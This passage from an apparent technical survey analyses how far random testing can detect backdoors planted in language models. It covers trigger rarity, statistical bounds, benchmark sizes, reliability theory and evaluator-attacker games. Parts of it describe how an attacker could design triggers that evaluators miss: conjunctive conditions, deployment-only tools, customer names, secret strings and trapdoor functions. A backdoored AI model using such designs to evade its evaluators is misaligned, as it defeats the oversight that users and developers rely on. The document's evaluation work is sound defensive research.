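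Increasing n helps little against a date trigger, because the prompts are not independent with respect to the date. A million prompts run in 2025 with the current date would all fail to meet the condition. A single prompt dated 2026 would probably expose the backdoor if someone examined the commands as well as the reply. Misfires could also reveal it. Five of the six models fired in 0.2% to 0.6% of conversations with earlier dates, which would mean thousands of malicious commands in a million similar conversations. The sixth did not misfire in 1,000 conversations.

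This precision depended on the training data. In 161 training runs, the smaller model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Among the runs in which it did learn the backdoor, the model fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts in 31 of the 36 runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, but in only 7 of the 27 runs with fewer clean examples. With the smallest clean set, 795 examples, the median model fired on 94% of untriggered prompts, so an ordinary test would have caught it immediately.

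All the triggered examples were from 2026, so the results do not show whether a model had learned "2026 or later" or just "2026". The difference matters to an attacker who wants the backdoor to keep working after 2026, and to an evaluator deciding which future dates to test.

A later event can serve as a trigger, just as a date can. Pallakonda and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training data ends. An evaluator cannot test with a real headline before the event, but can invent plausible ones. Once the model is deployed, news of the event has to reach it through a user, a search result or a document, so δ depends on how often that happens.

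### Features of the deployment

In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) treats the trigger as a function T(x, e, m, h) that equals 1 when the trigger condition holds. Here x is the user's input; e is the environment, including tool descriptions and retrieved documents; m is the memory that persists between conversations; and h is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and permissions. Someone who tests the model in a plain chat window varies only x. If the condition depends on one of the other three, ε may be zero however many prompts the tester tries.

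Suppose the coding model inserts a flaw only when it has a tool for publishing code to live servers, and 5% of real requests come from deployments with that tool. The backdoor would fire 5 million times a day, but a million test prompts sent without the tool would never trigger it. The evaluator can estimate ε and δ by comparing the tools in the test setup with those in customers' setups, and can do the same for region and language.

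An attacker can choose a much narrower target by using an account name as the trigger. If one customer sends 1 in 100,000 of a service's 100 million daily requests, a trigger on that customer's name would fire 1,000 times a day, always against the same victim. Tests that never use the name will miss it. The attacker needs no access to the customer's system if the operator already includes the account name in the model's instructions.

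Some trigger conditions build up over time. A trigger might require the user to ask for a login page first and a payment form several messages later, so a test made of single prompts cannot set it off. A trigger can also be a record in the model's memory, which the user may have created innocently or an outsider may have planted through a document. In Zhang and Pei's attack, the server that receives the stolen data sends back text containing more trigger words. The agent repeats them in its answer, and they can set off the backdoor again on the next turn even if the user's new message contains none.

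These routes also affect who can supply a conjunction. Matsuoka describes a scenario in which someone puts a particular combination of ordinary ideas into a routine email, which agents across an organization retrieve automatically. The sender doesn't have to be the person who planted the backdoor. A conjunction like trigger B could fire by accident a few times a day and also on demand. The scenario is a threat analysis that combines separately demonstrated parts, and by August 2026 Matsuoka had found no public case of the whole attack.

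### What small planted models leave unknown

The planted models in these experiments had between 4 and 20 billion parameters, and the results do not show how size affects precision. In Zhang and Pei's experiment, the largest model misfired slightly less often than the smallest, but the models came from different developers. In SilentCall, whose models all came from one family, the larger models misfired slightly more often, but the sample was small. Neither result supports a forecast for frontier models, the most capable models that leading companies build.

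A more capable model might learn the meaning of a condition when a small model would learn only its wording. The small model that Santos-Grueiro trained to distinguish evaluation from deployment mostly failed when the announcement was reworded. If frontier models generalize better, an attacker could use more complicated conditions, including "this is a test", with fewer misfires. But they might also carry out the payload in situations the attacker didn't intend. These experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

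They also cannot show whether anyone can train a model to act only on a condition as rare as trigger B. With 5,000 general queries, Zhang and Pei could detect a misfire rate of about 1 in 1,000. A model with no misfires in 1,000 prompts, like the best one in SilentCall, could still have a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. To find out whether a planted model misfires less often than trigger B occurs, researchers would have to send it tens of millions of prompts that do not satisfy its trigger.

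## Calculating what a clean random test proves

A model that does not misfire in 1,000 prompts could still have a true misfire rate of about 3 in 1,000. The short calculation behind that figure also shows how much any clean random test proves.

### The chance of missing a trigger

Suppose that one random test prompt satisfies the trigger with probability ε, that the payload then always appears, and that the judge always recognizes it. A single prompt misses the backdoor with probability 1 − ε. If the prompts are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n prompts miss is

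(1 − ε)^n

When ε is small, the chance of missing the trigger is almost exactly e^(−εn), so it depends only on εn, the expected number of hits. The chance is 37% with one expected hit, 5% with three, and 1% with 4.6.

An evaluator who is planning a test starts from the largest acceptable chance of missing, η, and solves (1 − ε)^n ≤ η for n. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln η. Since ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

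n ≥ ln η / ln(1 − ε)

| | Trigger A | Trigger B | Trigger C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for a 50% chance of detection | 693 | 5.5 million | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| Prompts for a 95% chance | 2,995 | 24 million | 5.5 × 10^19 |
| Prompts for a 99% chance | 4,603 | 37 million | 8.5 × 10^19 |
| Chance of detection with one million prompts | Practically 100% | 12% | About 5 in 10^14 |

The evaluator's million prompts are over 300 times as many as trigger A requires, but trigger B requires 24 million. A larger budget could cover that, since a service with 100 million requests a day handles 24 million in about six hours. No realistic budget could cover trigger C, because even at a million prompts a second, a 95% chance of finding it would take about 1.75 million years.

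If the payload sometimes fails to appear or the judge sometimes misses it, ε · f · d replaces ε. With f = 0.5 and d = 0.2, every prompt count in the table grows about tenfold. A 95% chance of catching the trigger then requires roughly 30,000 prompts for trigger A and 240 million for trigger B.

The formula holds only if ε is fixed and the prompts are independent. Such a series of trials is called a Bernoulli process, and *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) explains when running software counts as one. Each trial needs a defined starting state, an input and an outcome, and earlier trials must not affect later ones. In one example, a program has a counter that overflows after 255. Unless the tester resets the counter, the chance of failure depends on how many trials came before.

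Resetting a language model means starting a new conversation with an empty memory. But a test that resets the model each time can't find a trigger that depends on earlier tasks. If an agent's backdoor fires on the thousandth task it does for the same customer, a million one-task tests with a wiped memory will never reach it.

### Bounding the rate after a clean result

The evaluator usually doesn't know ε and has to run the calculation backwards. If the payload's true rate is p, the chance of n clean prompts is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls as p rises, so there is a highest rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

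p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, if nothing goes wrong in n trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research group of the security company APIsec, traces the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

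A million clean prompts therefore bound the payload's rate at 3 in a million. About 300,000 would have been enough to support the claim "fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests". But on a service with 100 million daily requests, a rate just under 3 in a million would produce nearly 300 flaws a day. Trigger B, with about 12 a day, is well below the bound.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than 1 in 20 such tests would come out clean. It is not the probability that the model's true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

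The rule of three is a special case of a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It works for any number of failures, k. The upper bound is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance of occurring:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, only the first term remains, and the equation is again (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Observing one payload in a million prompts raises the bound from 3.0 to 4.7 in a million, and observing two raises it to 6.3. The bound is exact for independent trials, so the evaluator doesn't need the approximation when n is small. Kaur calculates that 520 clean prompts give a bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, and 2,100 give 0.14%, or 1 in 701.

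### How far a clean result should change the odds

To estimate how likely the model is to have a backdoor, the evaluator needs the likelihood ratio of the clean result rather than a confidence bound. This ratio is the probability of a clean result if the model is backdoored, divided by the probability if it is not. If a model without a backdoor never produces the payload, it always gives a clean result, and the ratio is (1 − ε)^n, which is the chance of missing the trigger. The evaluator should multiply the prior odds of a backdoor by this ratio.

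Suppose the evaluator starts with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99. If the only possible trigger is A, a million clean prompts reduce the suspicion to almost zero. If it is B, the ratio is 0.88 and the suspicion falls to 0.88%. If it is C, the suspicion stays at 1%. An evaluator who considers all three equally likely averages the ratios to get 0.63, which leaves a suspicion of 0.63%, almost all of it divided between B and C. An evaluator who expects a competent attacker should give A less initial weight, and the clean result then lowers the suspicion even less.

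Kaur applies the likelihood ratio to two models that both cause harm sometimes. One has an elevated harm rate, p, and the other an acceptable rate, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of n clean prompts is then

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

With 520 prompts, p = 1 in 1,000 and r = 0.5, it comes to 0.77, so the clean result lowers the odds of the elevated rate by only 23%. To bring the ratio down to a target τ, the evaluator needs

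n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

The table gives Kaur's budgets for r = 0.5.

| Effect of a clean result on the odds | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Divides them by 10 (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides them by 100 (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

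If a sound model never produces the payload, r is 0 and the evaluator needs about half as many prompts. In both cases, the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to how rare the harm is.

Kaur derives the target from the harm a wrong decision would do: τ = 1/(L × O), where O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe and L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. With odds of 1 to 99 and L = 10,000, the target is about 0.01, which takes 4,600 prompts for trigger A and 37 million for trigger B. With L = 100, the target is 0.99, and 11 prompts are enough for trigger A. Nobody has good data on how often insiders plant backdoors, so the prior odds are a guess, and the rule can be used to justify almost any number of prompts.

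### Comparing a clean result with one failure

Kaur also asks when a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. One harmful output in n prompts has the likelihood ratio

(1/r) · [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

With 520 prompts, p = 1 in 1,000 and r = 0.5, this is 1.54, so one failure raises the odds of the elevated rate by 54%, while a clean test lowers them by 23%. The two results are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or 1 in 750 for 520 prompts. At higher rates a clean test is stronger evidence, and Kaur calculates that at p = 1 in 100 it carries 1.4 times as much information as one failure.

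At p = 1 in 100, a test with one harmful output and a test with none both favor the safer model. In 520 prompts, the more harmful model would produce about 5.2 harmful outputs on average, and the safer one 2.6. One harmful output is fewer than expected from either model, and it reduces the odds of the elevated rate to about 15% of what they were. A test with no harmful outputs reduces them to 7%. With 520 prompts, a single harmful output favors the safer model when p exceeds about 1 in 375.

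This comparison does not apply to a planted backdoor. If a model without the backdoor never produces the payload, one confirmed payload proves that the backdoor exists, no matter how many other prompts produce clean outputs. Kaur similarly argues that a reproducible harmful output shows that a model can produce it, and that finding no such output is very weak evidence against that ability if the conditions for it are rare.

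### What eight public benchmarks are large enough to show

Kaur applied these formulas to eight public test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. The central figure is the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces a clean result. Kaur calculates this with the miss formula and calls it the false-certification probability. The table below adds trigger B and the million-prompt budget to Kaur's calculation.

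| True rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | 1,000,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (trigger A) | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
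| 1 in 8 million (trigger B) | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 88.2% |

If a harm occurs once in 100 prompts on average, it takes 299 prompts to bring the probability of missing it below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are at least that large. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts, it takes 2,995, which is more than any of the suites contains. A model with this lower rate of harm would pass AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

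Comparing two models takes even more prompts. If one model causes harm on 1 in 100 prompts and another on 1 in 200, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the suites in the audit, the chance would be between 15% and 59%.

The audit measures little beyond the size of the suites, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and used the same ones for every suite. Two of the eight suites, XSTest and SafetyBench, are not designed to provoke harm. XSTest checks whether models refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur acknowledges both points. The row for trigger A also assumes that 1 in 1,000 of the suite's prompts satisfies the trigger. If the trigger is an ordinary coding topic, there is no reason to expect that rate in a set of harmful requests.

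Kaur concludes that below a certain harm rate the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, r = 0.5 and a target of halving the odds, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur presents this as an impossibility theorem, but it depends on a prompt budget that someone chose. An evaluator who can run 5.5 million prompts can halve the odds of trigger B, though no budget would be enough for trigger C.

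### Prompts from the same template

These figures overstate the value of a test if its prompts are not independent. Test writers often start with a few hundred templates and produce many variants of each, and variants of one template tend to give the same result. The usual correction is the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 variants per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. A million prompts are therefore equivalent to about 294,000 independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean result rises from 3 to about 10 in a million.

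Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide for rare events and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate. Catching trigger A with 95% probability takes 2,995 independent prompts. For clustered prompts, multiplying by 3.4 gives about 10,200, but a beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives about 6,100.

The loss is much greater when the template determines whether the trigger is present. Suppose the evaluator writes 1,000 templates, each on a randomly chosen topic, and generates 1,000 variants of each. All variants of a template share its topic, so ρ is 1 and the design effect is 1,000. The million prompts include only 1,000 random draws of a topic, so the test has a 37% chance of missing trigger A.

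Running one prompt repeatedly is the extreme case, because the trigger has only one chance to be present. Repetition helps if the payload appears only some of the time, but it can also make a published result hard to interpret. As Kaur recounts, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to 4 of the prompts. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts with a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive single responses, and the card does not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

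### Failure rates of one in a billion

Aviation engineers faced the same calculation decades before anyone tested language models. Under American guidance, critical aircraft systems should have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it could still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

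In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such a rate. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that may fail with probability 10^-9 on a 10-hour flight, or about once in 10^10 hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

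They model failure with the miss formula, counting inputs over time. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second processes 360,000 on a 10-hour flight. To meet the requirement, it may fail on at most about 2.8 in 10^15 inputs. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 10^15 clean inputs.

Butler and Finelli found one case where testing is practical. If a system receives only one input a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test lasts 16 days instead of a million years. The length of the test depends on how many inputs the system will process in use compared with how many the tester can run. This comparison is unfavorable for the coding model, which handles far more requests in a day than the evaluator can test.

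Random testing still takes too long if programmers fix the faults it finds. Butler and Finelli used data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once they had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Common faults show up early, which leaves the rare ones for last. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time.

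Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the probability that a program runs for a further time t after a clean test of length t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance that the system will run for as long again without failure is therefore one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe that many, which takes about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge can make up for a shorter test, but only if it is very strong. In the simplest version of the model, prior belief counts as a number of failure-free hours already observed. Someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only 1,000 needs prior belief equivalent to the other 999,000.

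By the same formula, a million clean prompts give even odds that the next million ordinary requests will all be clean. The coding service handles that many in under 15 minutes. However, the formula starts from total ignorance, treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is a poor starting point for judging a planted backdoor. It gives no weight to the most likely case, that the model has no backdoor and the rate is exactly zero. It also gives a rate below 1 in a million only a one-in-a-million chance, although a careful attacker would choose a rate that low.

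### Later replies

Some of these limits have changed. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast, cheap computers had made far longer simulated tests possible. With more test runs, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle are completely trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although others had often quoted them as doing so. What a test can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

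They also distinguished evidence about whether a program has any faults from evidence about how often it fails if it does. A record of good engineering practice is evidence about the first but weak evidence about the second. The distinction also applies well to backdoors. Records of who had access to the training data and the weights help us judge whether someone planted a backdoor, while a random test helps us estimate how often the payload appears if someone did.

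In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) argued that it is usually wrong to treat software as a series of independent trials. A program that fails on 29 February could run without a fault for 35,040 hours from 1 March 2016, then fail on 29 February 2020. They also argued that software evades statistical modeling if it contains malicious features that wait for conditions chosen by an attacker. Such software may work normally for years.

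Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, replied that failing to sample the dates on which a program will run is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistics. They agreed that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of 10^-9 in advance. But many safety requirements are less strict. The main software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail on at most 1 demand in 1,000, because other systems backed it up, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that it met this limit.

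Ladkin argued that if a hidden feature's trigger turns up at random in ordinary use, the payload is just another failure, and the usual statistical models count it correctly. If it does not, the models run into difficulty. By this standard, triggers A and B are ordinary statistical problems, one easy and one requiring much more testing, as long as the attacker leaves them to chance. The models do not cover trigger C at all, because how often it appears in use depends on when someone decides to send the string.

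### Estimating rare behavior from fewer samples

Evaluators who only count harmful outputs ignore useful information. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response, so an evaluator who can read those probabilities can see how likely a particular harmful response is without waiting for the model to produce it. That response might have a one-in-a-billion chance after one prompt and a one-in-a-thousand chance after another.

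*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses these elicitation probabilities to forecast how risk grows with the number of requests. The forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a billion among 1,000 test queries, 1 in 100 million among 10,000, and 1 in 10 million among 100,000. On a plot with logarithmic scales, these points lie on a straight line. Extending the line to a billion queries predicts that the worst of them will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the harmful response.

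The forecast removes the need to test a billion queries. The researchers argue that forecasting for a much larger deployment requires only slightly more extrapolation on the plot than forecasting for a large one. They acknowledge that the forecast relies on assumptions about how the model generalizes, and suggest checking how well the chosen distribution fits and whether the test queries capture the tail.

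A more recent paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates the probability that at least one of n future queries will have a harm probability above some threshold. If F is the share of queries at or below the threshold, this probability is 1 − F^n, where F^n is the miss formula with 1 − F in place of ε. The researchers tested the method on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, 7,725 in all. They estimated F from 30% of these and used it to predict the risk in the other 70%, with reliable results at various thresholds. This result is encouraging, but it is not a hard test of extrapolation, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first. Paraphrases are also clustered, and if versions of the same query fell into both sets, the prediction was easier still.

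In importance sampling, the evaluator draws prompts from a distribution in which the rare event is more common, then gives each hit a smaller weight to correct for this. Suppose each of trigger B's three conditions appears in half of the evaluator's prompts instead of 1 in 200. All three then appear together in 1 prompt out of 8. Each condition is 100 times as common as in ordinary requests, so each hit gets a weight of 1/100³, or one millionth. The estimated rate is one eighth of a millionth, or 1 in 8 million, which is correct. Just 23 of these prompts have a 95% chance of exposing the backdoor. But the evaluator has to know which three conditions to make more common. Without a list of candidate conditions, the method needs some sign that one prompt is closer to the harmful behavior than another.

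Another method, activation extrapolation, requires access to the model's internal activity, so it is not a black-box test. The evaluator records that activity on a sample of inputs, fits a simple probability distribution to it, and calculates how often activity drawn from that distribution would lead to an output too rare to observe. The estimate for very rare outputs depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

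### Why an isolated trigger defeats extrapolation

Extrapolation works when rare cases are more extreme versions of common ones, as when a great flood comes from the same rain and rivers as a small one. A well-made trigger doesn't follow this pattern. A model with trigger B almost never produces the payload when one or two of the conditions hold, and almost always produces it when all three do. The million test prompts most likely contain no request that meets all three, so the highest elicitation probabilities among them come from ordinary prompts. A line through those points describes how ordinary prompts vary. It may predict the risk of accidental harm quite well and still give no indication of the backdoor.

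Littlewood and Strigini identified this problem in ordinary software. Engineers can test a mechanical part under more stress than it will meet in use and conclude that it will survive normal conditions. They cannot draw the same kind of conclusion about software, because its output can change abruptly between similar inputs and its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events.

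Butler and Finelli gave an example of how misleading the extrapolation can be. Suppose that several versions of a program run side by side and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, any two versions will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, and the testers may conclude that the failures are independent.

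Real planted triggers may be less isolated than this. Although its training included near misses, Lamerton and Roger's politically loyal model sometimes misfired in conversations that resembled its trigger. If a model with trigger B had a similar weakness, the payload might be slightly more probable in requests that met two of the three conditions. A million ordinary requests contain about 75 of these, so an evaluator who can read the model's probabilities might notice a pattern even if no payload appeared. Researchers could test this by planting conjunctive triggers, varying the number of near misses in training, and measuring how much the payload's probability rises in requests that almost meet the trigger.

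For trigger C, even a large leak of this kind would not help. If the model also responded to any string with one wrong character out of 16, 241 strings would work instead of one, and a million random guesses would still have only about a 1 in 77 billion chance of hitting any of them.

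## Checking whether the result holds when the attacker plans around the test

If a model never produces the payload on a million random prompts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the payload's rate is below 3 in a million for prompts of the same kind. The result puts no limit on the rate for other requests, so an attacker who knows how the company tests can look for a trigger that is common in customers' requests but absent from the tests.

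### Moving a bound from testing to use

In the earlier example, the backdoor fires only when the model has a tool for publishing code. The test setup lacks this tool, but 5% of real requests come with it, so the trigger rate is ε = 0 in testing and δ = 0.05 in use. The payload's rate is below 3 in a million on the test distribution but 50,000 in a million on the use distribution. Another billion test prompts would lower that bound for the test distribution without changing the rate in use.

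To apply a bound from testing to real use, the evaluator has to assume a limit on how much the two input distributions differ. One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, τ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of inputs. The payload's rate in use can exceed its rate in testing by at most τ. Srivastava uses this measure to bound the error when evaluators replace real requests with a stand-in. It helps very little with rare harms, because even a τ of 1% raises the bound from 3 in a million to just over 1 in 100, which would allow the payload to appear a million times a day on a service with 100 million daily requests.

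It would help more to know that no set of inputs is more than K times as common in use as in testing. The payload's rate in use would then be at most K times its rate in testing, so with K = 10, a bound of 3 in a million in testing becomes 30 in a million in use. But the evaluator would have to believe this about every possible condition, including ones nobody has thought of, while the attacker looks for the condition with the highest ratio. The publishing tool already makes that ratio infinite, because it appears in use but never in testing.

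### A lower bound on the evaluator's error

In a single-author preprint from February 2026, Srivastava calculates how wrong an evaluator must sometimes be when δ is much larger than ε. The evaluator sends n random test prompts and estimates the model's average loss per request once it is deployed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is either safe, with average loss ℓ0, or backdoored, with average loss ℓ0 without the trigger and ℓ1 with it. L is |ℓ1 − ℓ0|. For example, if sound code has a loss of 0 and flawed code has a loss of 1, L is 1 for a backdoored model that always writes flawed code when the trigger is present and sound code when it is absent.

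In use, the backdoored model meets the trigger in a share δ of requests, so its average loss differs from the safe model's by δL. In testing, the two models behave identically unless a prompt satisfies the trigger, and the chance that no prompt does is (1 − ε)^n. The evaluator then has the same transcript whichever model it is, and no single estimate can be right for both. Srivastava concludes that for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

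(δL/4)(1 − ε)^n

For the publishing tool, this bound is 0.0125 for any n, so the estimate is off by at least 1.25 percentage points. A million test prompts would lower the bound to 1.1 points if the trigger appeared in 1 of 8 million prompts in the test distribution, and to almost zero if it appeared in 1 of 1,000.

The proof holds, and the constant could be twice as large. Srivastava counts an error only when the estimate falls nearer to the wrong model's loss. With identical transcripts and equal odds, this happens half the time, and the error is then at least half the gap between the two losses, which gives the factor of one quarter. But an estimate nearer to the right loss can also be off. Any estimate's distances from the two true values add up to at least the whole gap, so the average error is at least half the gap. For example, an evaluator who cannot tell a rate of 0 from a rate of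 5% can guess 2.5% and be wrong by 2.5 points either way, and no other guess does better on average.

Srivastava also states, incorrectly, that detecting a trigger with probability 1 − η requires at least ln(1/η)/ε random prompts. The proof shows only that this many are enough. For 95% detection of trigger A, the formula gives 2,996 prompts, while the exact miss formula gives 2,995. The relative difference is larger for common triggers. If half of all prompts satisfy the trigger, Srivastava's formula gives six prompts, but five are enough.

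### Evaluators who choose each prompt

The first bound assumes random prompts. A clever evaluator could study the model's answers and use them to choose the next prompt. To show that cleverness may not help, Srivastava constructs a trigger with no pattern to follow. A random hash function gives every possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger consists of all inputs with a number below ε. The hash comes from a family in which the numbers of any n inputs are independent, so the numbers of earlier prompts reveal nothing about the next one. Each new prompt has probability ε of hitting the trigger, however the evaluator chose it. The chance of any hit in n queries is therefore at most nε, and the bound on the error becomes

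(εL/4)(1 − nε)

This formula contains ε where the first one had δ. Srivastava points out that the random hash makes any particular request a trigger with probability ε, so the expected share of triggers among real requests is ε, the same as in testing. If ε is 1 in 8 million and the evaluator makes a million queries, the lower bound on the evaluator's error is only about 1 in 37 million, because the harm itself is rare. An attacker could not use this method to make a trigger that is rare in tests but common in use.

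The proof also has a gap because it treats the backdoored model's loss in use as always equal to its average over all possible hashes. If a product receives only ten different requests, the evaluator can send all ten and learn the exact loss. The error is then 0, but the formula still gives a minimum error above 0. The theorem needs the condition that real requests are spread over far more inputs than the evaluator can send. This is a fair assumption for a general coding model, but perhaps not for a model that fills in one standard form.

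Srivastava's extension to payloads that only partly change the output also contains a slip. It multiplies the adaptive bound by 1 − c, where c measures how much the payload's outputs differ from safe ones and equals 1 when they differ completely. The bound is therefore zero at c = 1, although Srivastava says it matches the original theorem, which gives a positive bound in that case.

### A trigger that only the deployment can produce

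Srivastava uses a cryptographic tool, the trapdoor one-way function, to create a large gap between ε and δ even when the evaluator chooses each prompt. Such a function is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Every request carries two b-bit strings, x and π, and satisfies the trigger if applying the function to π gives x. An evaluator who draws both strings at random satisfies the trigger with probability 2^−b. The deployment software holds the trapdoor and uses it to compute the matching π for each x, so every real request satisfies the trigger. The trigger rate is therefore almost 0 in testing and 1 in use.

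This works only if the evaluator cannot compute the function. Otherwise the evaluator could pick any π, compute x from it, and trigger the payload on the first try by sending the pair. Srivastava states this condition and explains why the result fails without it.

But the condition is still too weak for the proof. One-wayness means the function is hard to reverse on a randomly chosen output, but the evaluator can choose an easy one. RSA, the best-known trapdoor function, raises a number to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after division by a large number. Plain RSA turns 1 into 1 for every key, so an evaluator who knows only that the trigger uses RSA can set off the backdoor by sending 1 as both strings. The construction needs a function for which nobody without the key can produce any matching pair, which is closer to what digital signatures are designed to provide.

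An attacker could get most of the same effect from trigger C, without any number theory. If the deployment software added the secret string to every request, ε would be about 1 in 2^64 per random guess and δ would be 1. In both versions, the evaluator could activate the trigger by resending a copy of a real request with its strings intact. Srivastava's theorem rules this out because it assumes the evaluator has no access to real requests.

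### The contest as a search game

The attacker and the evaluator are in a game where the attacker hides a trigger and the evaluator searches for it. Suppose there are N equally plausible triggers and each query can test one of them. If the attacker picks a trigger at random, any n queries will find it with probability at most n/N, by the hash argument with ε = 1/N. If the evaluator tests n different candidates at random, the chance of detection is exactly n/N whichever trigger the attacker picks. Neither side can improve on n/N as long as the other plays at random.

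If a backdoor targets a single customer, the candidate triggers are the customers' account names. With 10 million accounts and a million queries, the evaluator has a 10% chance of testing the right one. For trigger C, N is 2^64 and the chance is about 5 in 10^14, the same as before. The evaluator can do better when several candidate triggers fit in one prompt, because that prompt tests them all at once.

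The evaluator keeps the n/N chance of detection only by choosing the tests at random and keeping the choice secret. If the company tests the same million account names before every release, an insider who has seen the list will pick one of the other nine million, and the chance of detection falls to zero. The insider may well have access to the test files. It is therefore safest for someone outside the training team to draw the tests after the developers have frozen the model's weights. Even if the chosen prompts stay secret, the insider may know how the evaluator draws them and can choose a trigger that this method hardly ever produces.

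Some triggers are worth more to an attacker than others, and the evaluator should test those more often, but not every time. Suppose there are two triggers, worth 3 and 1 to the attacker, and the evaluator can test only one. If the evaluator always tests the first, the attacker uses the second and gains 1. If the evaluator chooses by tossing a fair coin, the attacker uses the first and gains 1.5 on average. The best plan is to test the first trigger with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4, so that the attacker gains only 0.75 on average with either trigger.

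### Sampling real traffic

If the evaluator draws the tests from real requests, gives every request the same chance of selection, and keeps each request's files, tools and instructions attached, then ε equals δ for any trigger the insider could have chosen. A million clean requests then bound the harm from all triggers that already occur in the traffic at 3 in a million, without anyone having to guess what those triggers are. If the judge recognizes only one flaw in five, the bound rises to 15 in a million.

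Sampling real traffic can catch triggers that synthetic tests would never contain. A customer who sends 1 in 100,000 requests will supply about ten requests in a sample of a million, and the chance of the sample including none is about 1 in 22,000. A backdoor triggered by this customer's name would therefore very probably fire in the test, unless the company had removed customers' names from its logs to protect their privacy.

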